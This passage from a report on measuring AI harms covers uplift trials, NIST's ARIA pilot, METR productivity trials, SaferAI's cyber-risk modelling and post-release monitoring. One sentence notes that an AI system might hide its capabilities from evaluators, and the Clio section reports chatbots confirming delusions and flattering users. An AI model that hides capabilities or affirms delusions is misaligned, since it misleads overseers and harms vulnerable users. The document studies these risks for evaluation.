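The trial would have needed 634 people, about four times as many as took part. Detecting a rarer harm, such as one that rises from one person in 1,000 to two, would take about 23,500 people in each group. For any rare outcome that doubles from a rate of *p*₁, the formula gives roughly 23.5/*p*₁ people per group, so an outcome ten times rarer needs ten times as many participants.

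Few evaluators could afford a trial of that size to measure a chatbot's effect on an outcome such as psychiatric emergencies. They can instead measure something more common that happens earlier on the same pathway. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 such steps, and people with AI did better at 21 of them. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When all five tasks were pooled in a statistical model, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the rate without AI, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

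The researchers chose the pooled model after they saw how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. Getting further through the early steps may also never lead to a finished product. The results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help, and make a large boost on a typical task unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Since the same models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, the results are good evidence that benchmark scores alone cannot measure uplift.

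### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to connect scripted tests with tests involving people in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The pilot, ARIA 0.1, put every application through three levels of testing: model testing with scripted messages, red teaming, and field testing, in which people used the application as they might at home. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

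Testing dangerous requests on members of the public would be unwise, so the ARIA pilot used the harmless proxies described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024).

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Easier access to dangerous information |
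| Meal Planner | Suit recipes to a person's diet and allergies | Worse performance for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | False statements made with confidence |

Seven trained annotators labelled 508 dialogues between testers and applications, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications:

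| | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 2.29 | 6.30 | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.55 | 3.39 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 4.29 | 2.80 | 2.36 |
| Total (the worst of the three) | 4.29 | 6.30 | 2.88 |

The field-testing score for TV Spoilers can serve as an example of the calculation. Annotators judged the dialogues on seven points, such as whether the information was up to date, and the average of the seven scores is 3.58. The people who used the application answered five questions, with scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0. Here NIST took the median, or middle value, which is 5.00. The score for field testing is the average of the two:

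(3.58 + 5.00) / 2 = 4.29.

That is higher than the scores for model testing and red teaming, so it becomes the application's total.

The choice of the median affects which level comes out worst. The mean of the users' five scores is 3.33, which would have lowered the field-testing score to 3.46 and made the total 3.55. Red teaming would have been the worst level, so a developer reading the results would have worried about attackers instead of ordinary users.

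The individual answers are more informative than the total. The three scores of 5.00 came from questions about whether the application was helpful, complete and satisfying. The 0 came from the question about spoilers and means that users saw none. The application may have withheld too much, which would prevent spoilers but leave users dissatisfied. NIST counts withholding permitted information as a violation, just as it does revealing a forbidden plot twist.

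For the Meal Planner, model testing gave by far the worst score. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the NIST paper that explains the index, gives several possible reasons. Users may have missed mistakes that the annotators caught, the model may have performed badly on scripted messages, or the script may have been unlike real meal planning. One of the script's eight messages asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". If users did miss mistakes, their good ratings are weak evidence of safety, since someone with an allergy may not recognise a dangerous ingredient until after the meal.

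Because the worst level sets the total score, good results at one level can't hide bad ones at another. But a handful of results can then determine the whole score, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the Meal Planner's high scores came from small samples. The three applications had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers in total. The index did not yet include a measure of uncertainty, and NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

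ARIA's field testing revealed little about second-order effects. Testers reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip, and whether they would use the application again. NIST did not follow their later behaviour, so we don't know how many did any of these things. Every field tester used an application, so there was no comparison group planning meals with, say, a cookbook. The applications also had to reset after each session, so the testing could not detect effects that depend on a chatbot remembering its user.

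Messaging the testers a week later would have been an easy improvement. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, so other organisations can now try adding this follow-up to their own.

### Old models and short follow-ups

By the time researchers have recruited people, run a trial and analysed the results, developers have usually released better models.

| Trial | AI that participants used | Dates |
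|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Trial in autumn 2023, paper in July 2024 |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Paper in March 2025 |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro | Trial from February to June 2025, paper in July 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, GPT-4.5 and others | Trial from June to August 2025, paper in February 2026 |

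How fast a result goes out of date depends on what caused it. The novices in the biology trial got limited help partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a better model may not make that mistake. The Turkish pupils learned less because they relied on GPT-4 too much, and they could rely even more on a model that solves more problems. An assessor should therefore be quicker to discard an old finding that AI was little help than one that people relied on it too much.

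Hong and colleagues reduced the delay by adding new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 in August 2025. This kept the trial current but made the result harder to attribute to any one model. Researchers could also keep the protocol, laboratory and ethics approval ready, and repeat a smaller version of the trial with each new generation of models.

Short follow-ups are a separate weakness, and the release of newer models doesn't account for them. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues published a Stanford review of the evidence on generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in the repository, only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Many of the others were descriptive studies or reviews that didn't try to test cause and effect. But even among the 201 recent papers with a randomised or similar design, only 32 passed the screening. The first stage was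 automated and may have wrongly rejected some good papers.

Some of the American studies found that pupils or students still did better three days to a week after using AI. None of the 52 papers establishes whether such gains last longer. Most of the recent studies also took place in universities, so their results may not apply to schools.

The review helps to interpret the Turkish trial. In newer studies, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. Walker and colleagues think the results may have differed because of how students used the chatbots, since people can ask a chatbot to explain an idea or to do the work for them. They add that the evidence does not establish this, because the students, tasks and tools also differed. A trial could test it by randomly assigning some pupils to a chatbot that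 only explains and others to the same chatbot without that restriction, which is close to what Bastani and colleagues did.

Pooling many studies does not solve these problems if the studies or the methods used to pool them are poor. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 published papers that pool earlier research on AI in education. All 39 had reached a positive conclusion, but the audit found serious flaws in this research that peer reviewers had missed.

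### People who refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial with software developers in August 2025, when many had begun to use AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the original study and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

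Even these wide intervals don't account for the biggest source of error. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

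Suppose AI halves the time for three tasks in ten and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves 15 percent of a developer's time. But if developers withhold all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving, however many developers take part.

METR concludes that developers were probably working faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster. It is considering shorter and more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would drive away even more of the keenest AI users.

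Selective participation can also hide harm. If parents who worry about chatbots keep their children out of a school trial, and those children are more vulnerable than average, the chatbot will look safer than it is. Evaluators should at least record who declines and why, and compare those who decline with those who take part on whatever they can measure. Studies without random assignment can include people who would never join a trial, but it is harder to tell from them what the chatbot caused.

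### Spillover

A trial compares people who received a system with people who did not, on the assumption that the system does not affect the second group. Spillover is an effect on people outside the group that received the system, and it can make the trial overestimate or underestimate the system's effect.

A trial can underestimate a chatbot's effect if people in the control group also get its answers. Suppose a chatbot lowers pupils' exam marks by 10 points, and 30 percent of the control group get its answers from friends. The control group's average falls by 3 points, so the measured harm is 7 points instead of 10. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues put the two groups in separate rooms, used firewalls to block AI tools for the control group, and did not let participants use email or messaging. In the exit survey, only four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally,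 and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

Competition can cause an error in the opposite direction. In a trial, 1,000 people might apply for 100 interviews, with half of them given an AI system that improves their applications. If those with the system get 60 of the interviews and the others get 40, the system appears to raise a person's chances by half, from 8 to 12 percent. But if everyone used it, there would still be only 100 interviews, so the average applicant would gain nothing. Good results for individuals in a trial therefore may not hold when a whole market adopts a product.

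Evaluators can limit spillover by assigning whole classes, schools or towns together. The price is a loss of precision, because pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to get similar results. If each class has *m* pupils, and a fraction *ρ* of the variation in marks lies between classes, the trial needs

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

times as many pupils as one that assigns them individually. With 20 pupils per class and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 345 would in an individual trial. Assigning whole schools usually costs more still, because each school has so many pupils.

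Spillover may also be the effect an assessor wants to measure. In one of the first randomised trials of AI in real classrooms, researchers gave teachers an AI assistant and measured the effects on their students. The students became less motivated, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Those whose teachers were already weaker before the trial also scored lower on standardised final exams. A survey of the teachers, who were the product's only users, would probably have missed both effects.

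To measure such effects among pupils, researchers could give a chatbot to a quarter of the pupils in some schools, three-quarters in others and none in the rest. Comparing pupils who don't have the chatbot across the three groups of schools would show how they fare as more of their classmates use it. This would come close to testing a third-order effect, although no school can experiment on a national examination system.

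### Tasks too dangerous to test

Researchers cannot ethically test some of the most important questions directly, such as whether AI helps volunteers make a pathogen. Hong and colleagues instead had participants produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells, and they left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They also split the work into separate tasks, so no participant had to complete a project from start to finish. These choices made the trial safer but removed obstacles that a real attacker would face, and AI might help with those obstacles more or less than it helped with the tasks in the trial.

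ARIA's stand-ins resemble the real hazards much less closely. An application that keeps a television plot secret may still explain how to make a poison, because developers train models to refuse the two requests in different ways and may not train them to protect plots at all. Before relying on such a stand-in, evaluators could check whether applications that score well on it also do well in expert red teaming on the real hazard, since if they don't, the field test measures only how well people can extract spoilers.

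Trials on mental health have a similar limit. Researchers cannot knowingly assign people in a crisis to a chatbot that affirms their delusions. They can compare the current version of a product with one they expect to be safer, exclude people at high risk, and have clinicians watch for signs of distress. But the assessor is most worried about the people excluded, and a reassuring result may not apply to them.

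Review boards weigh these trade-offs. One approved the biology trial, and an advisory board assessed the risks of publishing the results. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* requires approval before anyone enrols human participants. Trials of ordinary products need similar care. The pupils who practised with GPT Base, for example, did worse in an exam on material they were supposed to learn. A school running such a trial can decide in advance how large a drop in marks would end it early, and set aside lessons afterwards for pupils who fall behind.

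## Estimating likelihood and severity

Benchmarks, red teams and trials show what a system can do and how people fare when they use it. Before a release, a developer or regulator usually also wants to know how often the system would cause harm and how severe that harm would be. No single test measures that, so assessors build a model of the harm and use test results to estimate the model's terms.

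SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating the likelihood and severity of AI risks in December 2025. It has six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate those factors for a world without AI, choose risk indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each factor changes with the score, and combine the answers by simulation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyber attacks.

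### From scenarios to a formula

A cyber scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of the three can give 560 combinations, which the SaferAI team cut to nine. The nine range from an amateur who redirects a small firm's invoice payments to a state that spies on defence companies. The team favoured attacks that were already common, dropped implausible pairings and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios where they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably.

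After drawing the pathway for a scenario, the team expresses it as four terms:

expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each of which assumes the earlier steps succeeded. The researchers picked the steps that each attack needs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and taking data out. If an attack needs five steps and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole attack works 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of the time. Help that raised every step to 90 percent would raise the total to 59 percent. If either of two routes can complete a step, and an attacker can try both independently, the step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), where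 *a* and *b* are the routes' probabilities of working.

Splitting a step into smaller ones makes each easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but it also commits the modeller to particular routes, and real attackers may take others. An expert asked only whether a group would get into a network can allow for routes that nobody listed.

The third step, the baseline, draws on police reports, security firms' statistics and past cases. In the scenario the team published in full, criminals break into a firm of 75 to 250 employees, copy its data, encrypt its computers and demand a ransom. To estimate the number of actors, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", who rent ransomware from larger gangs. They assumed that about 200 of these are crews of roughly ten people and that 40 percent of the crews target firms of this size, which leaves 80. If 40 percent of those both steal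 and encrypt data, 32 remain. If 29 percent of the 32 get in through a software flaw, the estimate is about ten crews, with a range of one to 40.

The researchers used three methods to estimate how many attacks a crew attempts each year. A crew's working hours allow about 150, past attacks suggest 350, and a crew that needs one ransom a month to stay motivated would have to attempt 400. The researchers settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. If about 10 percent of attempts succeed, ten crews would carry out about 200 successful attacks a year.

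An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities that one reviewer received, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, and a reviewer may notice a planted error more easily than a plausible guess that happens to be wrong.

### From a benchmark score to a term in the formula

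For the fourth step, the researchers looked for benchmarks that resembled the attack, that other researchers respected and that leading models had not yet mastered. They chose Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges mentioned earlier, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. In October 2025 the best results they used were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench.

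They found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they based even the terms for fraudulent emails on hacking scores. A model's ability to solve a cryptography puzzle is weak evidence of how well it can imitate a supplier's accountant.

Experts then estimate how the value of a term depends on a model's benchmark score. The researchers show them a benchmark task and ask what value the term would take if attackers had full access to a model that could reliably solve this task but nothing harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so that they can later estimate the term for a model with any score. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and answer again. They need not agree, because the researchers combine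 the second set of answers mathematically.

SaferAI had tried this on a single term in early 2025. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told experts that a criminal group had a 25 percent chance of developing and deploying working malware without AI. The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve everything in Cybench. They disagreed widely, and the researchers had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

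### A worked example

Suppose fraudsters send false invoices to school districts. All the numbers here are invented.

| Term | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per fraudster per year | 40 | 60 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $1.2 million | $3.78 million |

No term rises by more than half, yet the total more than triples, because the increases multiply.

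Point values hide how little anyone knows about fraudsters. Suppose experts are 90 percent sure that each term without AI lies between half and twice the value in the table. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each term from its range, multiplies the four, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, and each term is as likely to be a given multiple too high as too low, then *n* terms that are each uncertain by a factor of *k* have a product that is uncertain by a factor of

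*k*^√*n*.

The combined factor here is 2^√4, or 4, so 90 percent of the results lie between $0.3 million and $4.8 million. Multiplying the four lowest values would give $75,000, but all four terms are seldom that low at once.

Experts will probably be less sure about the world with AI. If each term in that estimate is uncertain by a factor of three, the total is uncertain by a factor of nine, giving a range of about $0.4 million to $34 million. AI could still make a difference even though the two ranges overlap heavily. Much of the uncertainty, such as the number of fraudsters, affects both totals in the same way, so the ratio between them may be better known than either total.

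Wide ranges also raise the average, because damage can be many times the central value but can't fall below zero. If the ranges are treated as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the average damage is about $1.7 million without AI and $9.2 million with it. The estimated increase is threefold using the point values and more than fivefold using the averages. This difference comes entirely from the experts' uncertainty, so a report should state which figure it uses.

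A regulator can also use the simulation to estimate the chance that expected damage, meaning the long-run average, exceeds a threshold. For a threshold of $10 million a year, that chance rises from about 0.6 percent to 23 percent. The chance of losing $10 million in a particular year is a different figure. Murray and colleagues likewise simulate only the experts' uncertainty about averages. They warn that this probably underestimates the total risk when rare, enormous losses are possible, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

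### Nine kinds of cyber attack

For the cyber study, the team approached 43 specialists, nine of whom estimated how AI would change the ransomware scenario. Each gave 50 estimates per round, for ten terms at five levels of difficulty, with a discussion between the two rounds. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. A human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

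With AI at its October 2025 capability level, the modeled total risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose further for an AI system that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others mainly from attacks that succeeded more often or cost victims more.

The team had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyber attacks in general. The largest increase was in fraudulent emails by amateurs, where the benchmarks are least relevant.

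The team compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied to estimate total risk. If three quantities were each 70 percent lower, the total would be 0.3³, or about 3 percent, of the human figure. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

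The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves and sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which makes no sense because the question assumes that the AI can do all the easier tasks too. The humans also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, which they had apparently not considered, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

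The estimated risk fell in the two exceptions, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts wrote that the AI tools of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and narrowing a lopsided range lowers its average, just as widening one raised the average in the invoice example. The fall may therefore reflect how Claude expresses uncertainty more than how AI affects these attacks.

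Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using them to compare risks and set priorities. Those comparisons could still mislead. If simulated experts underestimate quantities more than probabilities, scenarios in which AI mainly increases the number of attacks will rank too low. The human specialists' estimates are a better guide to the size of the ransomware risk, though they come from only nine volunteers. Models have improved greatly since October 2025, so an assessor using the study now should start from its higher capability level.

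### Bands instead of numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each scenario in one of six severity bands rather than make exact estimates. Assessors can judge severity by deaths, financial losses, lost jobs or environmental damage.

| Severity band | Deaths, at least | Event of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but not trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
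| 3. Severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

Assessors also choose one of nine likelihood bands. Eight of them each span a factor of ten, from "between 1 in 10 and certain" down to "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million", and the ninth covers events that are practically impossible. A grid then converts each combination of severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a severe event with a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is at level 5, and so is an extreme event with a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

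Bands suit risks that have no useful records. An expert who cannot say whether the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 7,000 may still be able to defend "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". Bands are also quicker to estimate and let assessors compare different kinds of harm on one scale. A finer estimate is unnecessary if the decision would be the same anywhere in the band.

The drawback of bands is that they hide large differences between risks. The severe band runs from 700 to 40,000 deaths, and each likelihood band spans a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell of the grid can differ almost 600-fold in expected deaths. In the invoice example, expected damage stays below $10 million, where the lowest severity band starts, with or without AI, so the bands would not show the tripling or the effect of a safeguard that halved the losses. Judging safeguards or comparing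 two versions of a product usually requires numerical estimates with ranges.

The two methods also treat disagreement differently. SaferAI's simulation gives each expert equal weight. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors compare their reasons and then keep the highest estimate that someone can justify, and they rate each part of the system by its worst scenario. Using the highest ratings makes sense for screening, when overlooking a catastrophe is the worst mistake, but the estimates lean towards caution, which matters when weighing a system's harms against its benefits.

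It makes sense to place every pathway in a band first, then build numerical models only for the serious ones that have enough data.

### Precision, dependence and missing scenarios

Critics can fairly say that such models are falsely precise, since the figure of ten ransomware crews comes from multiplying a series of rough guesses. SaferAI replies that others can show that a specific forecast, such as a tenfold increase in attacks, is wrong, whereas it is nearly impossible to refute a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase them.

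The ransomware model's estimate of 350 attempts a year may be ten times too high, and readers can discover this only because the team published its arithmetic. The estimate starts from records of about three or four successful attacks a year. The researchers treat these as attacks per person and multiply by ten for a ten-person crew. But several of the records count victims per affiliate, and elsewhere the researchers treat an affiliate as a whole crew. If the records already count attacks per crew, the estimate would be about 35, below the bottom of the study's range. Other records do concern individuals, so it is unclear which reading is right.

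A more technical problem is that the terms can depend on each other. If fraud becomes easier, more people will try it, so the probability of success and the number of actors rise together. In the invoice example without AI, if all four terms were high or low together, the range would be $75,000 to $19.2 million instead of $300,000 to $4.8 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between success and the number of actors, but they do capture some dependence. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones succeeded, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimistic expert's answers stay together.

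A single error could affect every term in the model. If evaluators fail to bring out what an AI system can do, or the system hides it, the benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every estimate that depends on them. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility, once included, to outweigh any other term.

A list of scenarios drawn largely from past attacks will also miss wholly new kinds of attack. The researchers think these probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible for common crimes such as invoice fraud, but it is less reassuring over longer periods or for rare attacks on power grids, where one new method could matter more than all the old ones. Adding up the nine results also would not give the total risk from cyber attacks, because the team had to make each scenario narrow before experts could estimate it.

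Two other omissions raise the estimates. The models leave out the safeguards that restrict attackers' access to the AI, and they leave out defenders who respond with AI. The first omission is easy to correct by multiplying the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The second is harder to correct because attackers will adapt to whatever defenders do.

### Checking a forecast against attack reports

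Agreement between human and simulated experts cannot validate a risk model, since both may be wrong. SaferAI proposes two better checks. Researchers could publish a prediction before a trial in which people attempt attacks with and without AI, then compare it with the result. They could also compare predictions with security firms' data. For example, one of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI can do every task in BountyBench, attacks per crew will rise substantially, enough for these firms to notice.

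To illustrate the second check, suppose someone forecasts that AI will raise the number of attacks sixfold within a year. A year later, a national security agency announces that AI-assisted attacks have risen sharply, and a privacy regulator is receiving 60 reports of data breaches a day, up from ten.

Both announcements fit the forecast, but neither confirms it. The agency gives no count to compare with the prediction. The regulator counts reported breaches, which depend on how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed, and how many victims notice and report the breach. A sixfold rise could come from three times as many attempts with twice the success rate, or from six times as many attempts with the same success rate.

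The regulator's count does not isolate AI's share either, because reports can rise for other reasons, such as a flaw in widely used software, a breach at one supplier that forces all its customers to report, or greater awareness of the duty to report. If these causes alone would have raised the rate to 20 a day, AI would account for 40 of the 60 daily reports, but if they would have raised it to 50, AI would account for 10. Isolating AI's share therefore requires an estimate of how many reports there would have been without AI.

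A fair test would start with a forecast published in advance that names the type of attack, the country, the period and the expected size of the change. Researchers would then need several years of monthly figures, counts of failed attempts as well as breaches, and a comparison with attacks that AI does little to help. They should also record what the best open and closed models could do each month, as Murray and colleagues recommend, because attackers use both and both keep improving.

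The test is better at showing that a model is wrong than that it is right. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and careful records show no change, something in the model is very probably wrong. If damage does rise tenfold, that supports the model less strongly, because several rival explanations would also fit the result.

### Harms without an attacker

SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyber attacks. Murray and colleagues believe it also suits chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, because these risks all involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. The method is harder to apply to loss of control, though, because there is no baseline risk without AI to compare against.

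They do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. When a firm hires fewer junior staff because its competitors do, its decision changes what the next firm will do, and there is no attempt that can be counted as a success or failure.

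## Observing what happens after release

To find harms that involve no attacker, such as disruption of the labour market, an assessor needs records of what happened after people started using the system. Three kinds of record are useful, and each leaves out different information.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | How often people have a certain kind of conversation, and about what | What they did afterwards, or would have done without the system |
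| Incident reports | That a harm can happen, and by what steps | How common the harm is |
| Comparisons of groups or periods | Whether an outcome changed more where people were more exposed to AI | Whether something else changed at the same time |

### Usage records

Developers store the conversations people have with their chatbots, so they can count how often something happens in them. Having researchers read the conversations would invade people's privacy, since many people describe their illnesses and marriages. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, in which language models read the conversations and researchers see only totals and summaries of groups of similar conversations.

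In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

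The analysis had four stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. Next, it summarised the behaviour in each conversation. Finally, software grouped similar summaries.

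| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential, share of all conversations | Signs that it happened, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

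The last column also includes cases with only moderate potential, so it is not a subset of the column before it. The severe cases in the first row are about 1,140 conversations in the sample. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day, though another product's users may behave differently. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

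The overall rate depends a lot on what people talk about. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of use. If programmers moved to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if its replies stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with conversations on which users had sent feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people sending feedback may have changed too. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits what happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

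The ratings are less certain than the percentages suggest. Over 95 percent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but by that standard a moderate case rated as severe counts as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that a few such mistakes could considerably inflate their measured rate. The same is true of OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The screening stage also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

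Conversation logs don't show what a user does afterwards unless the user returns and describes it. Someone may send a message that Claude drafted, regret it and never mention it to Claude. Some users did come back, and said of such messages that "it wasn't me". Because most presumably don't, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for harm that happened are probably a lower bound. That holds only if the cases they found are real, and a classifier can misread a conversation or a user's account may be untrue. The logs also can't show whether a person who acted on a delusion would have done so without Claude, because they contain no cases for comparison.

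Privacy rules limited the analysis to single conversations, so it could not follow a belief or habit that grew over months. The definition of disempowerment also leaves out most lost skills. For example, Sharma and colleagues do not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A pupil who can no longer do algebra would probably not count either. A school worried about pupils losing practice would need its own measure. A developer who wants to know what users did next could ask a random sample of them, with their consent, a few weeks later.

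### Incident reports

Many harms never appear in a developer's logs but do reach journalists, courts or regulators. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, lets anyone submit a report, usually a link to a news story. Editors review submissions and group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically searches news articles for incidents.

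One well-documented case is enough to prove that a risk pathway exists. It may also show which safeguard failed and who noticed first. An assessor mapping the consequences of a classroom chatbot can search these databases for earlier cases in schools and check that the map includes a pathway to each.

The number of cases is much harder to interpret, because

reports = users × share of users harmed × share of harms reported.

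Suppose a database lists 12 incidents with homework chatbots one year and 36 the next, while the number of pupils using them rises from 2 million to 8 million. If people report 2 percent of harms in both years, the rate of harm falls from 3 to 2.25 per 10,000 pupils, even though the count triples. If journalists lose interest and the share reported drops to 1 percent in the second year, the rate rises to 4.5 per 10,000. The database contains neither the number of users nor the share of harms reported, so an assessor cannot tell from it whether chatbots became safer.

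Comparing two incident databases can give a rough idea of how many incidents both miss. If one lists 40 incidents, another lists 30 and 12 appear in both, the second has found 30 percent of the first's cases. If it finds 30 percent of all incidents, the total is about 30/0.3, or 100. This assumes that the databases find cases independently. In practice both rely on the news, so they overlap more than independent databases would, and the estimate is too low. Neither database will include the pupils who gradually lost their algebra skills, because there was no single event to report.

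The EU's AI Act requires some developers to report "serious incidents", which it defines as those that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act gives providers of high-risk systems, which include software for grading pupils, 15 days to report most incidents, ten days for a death, and two days for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so vendors of these systems have to check when the duty applies to them.

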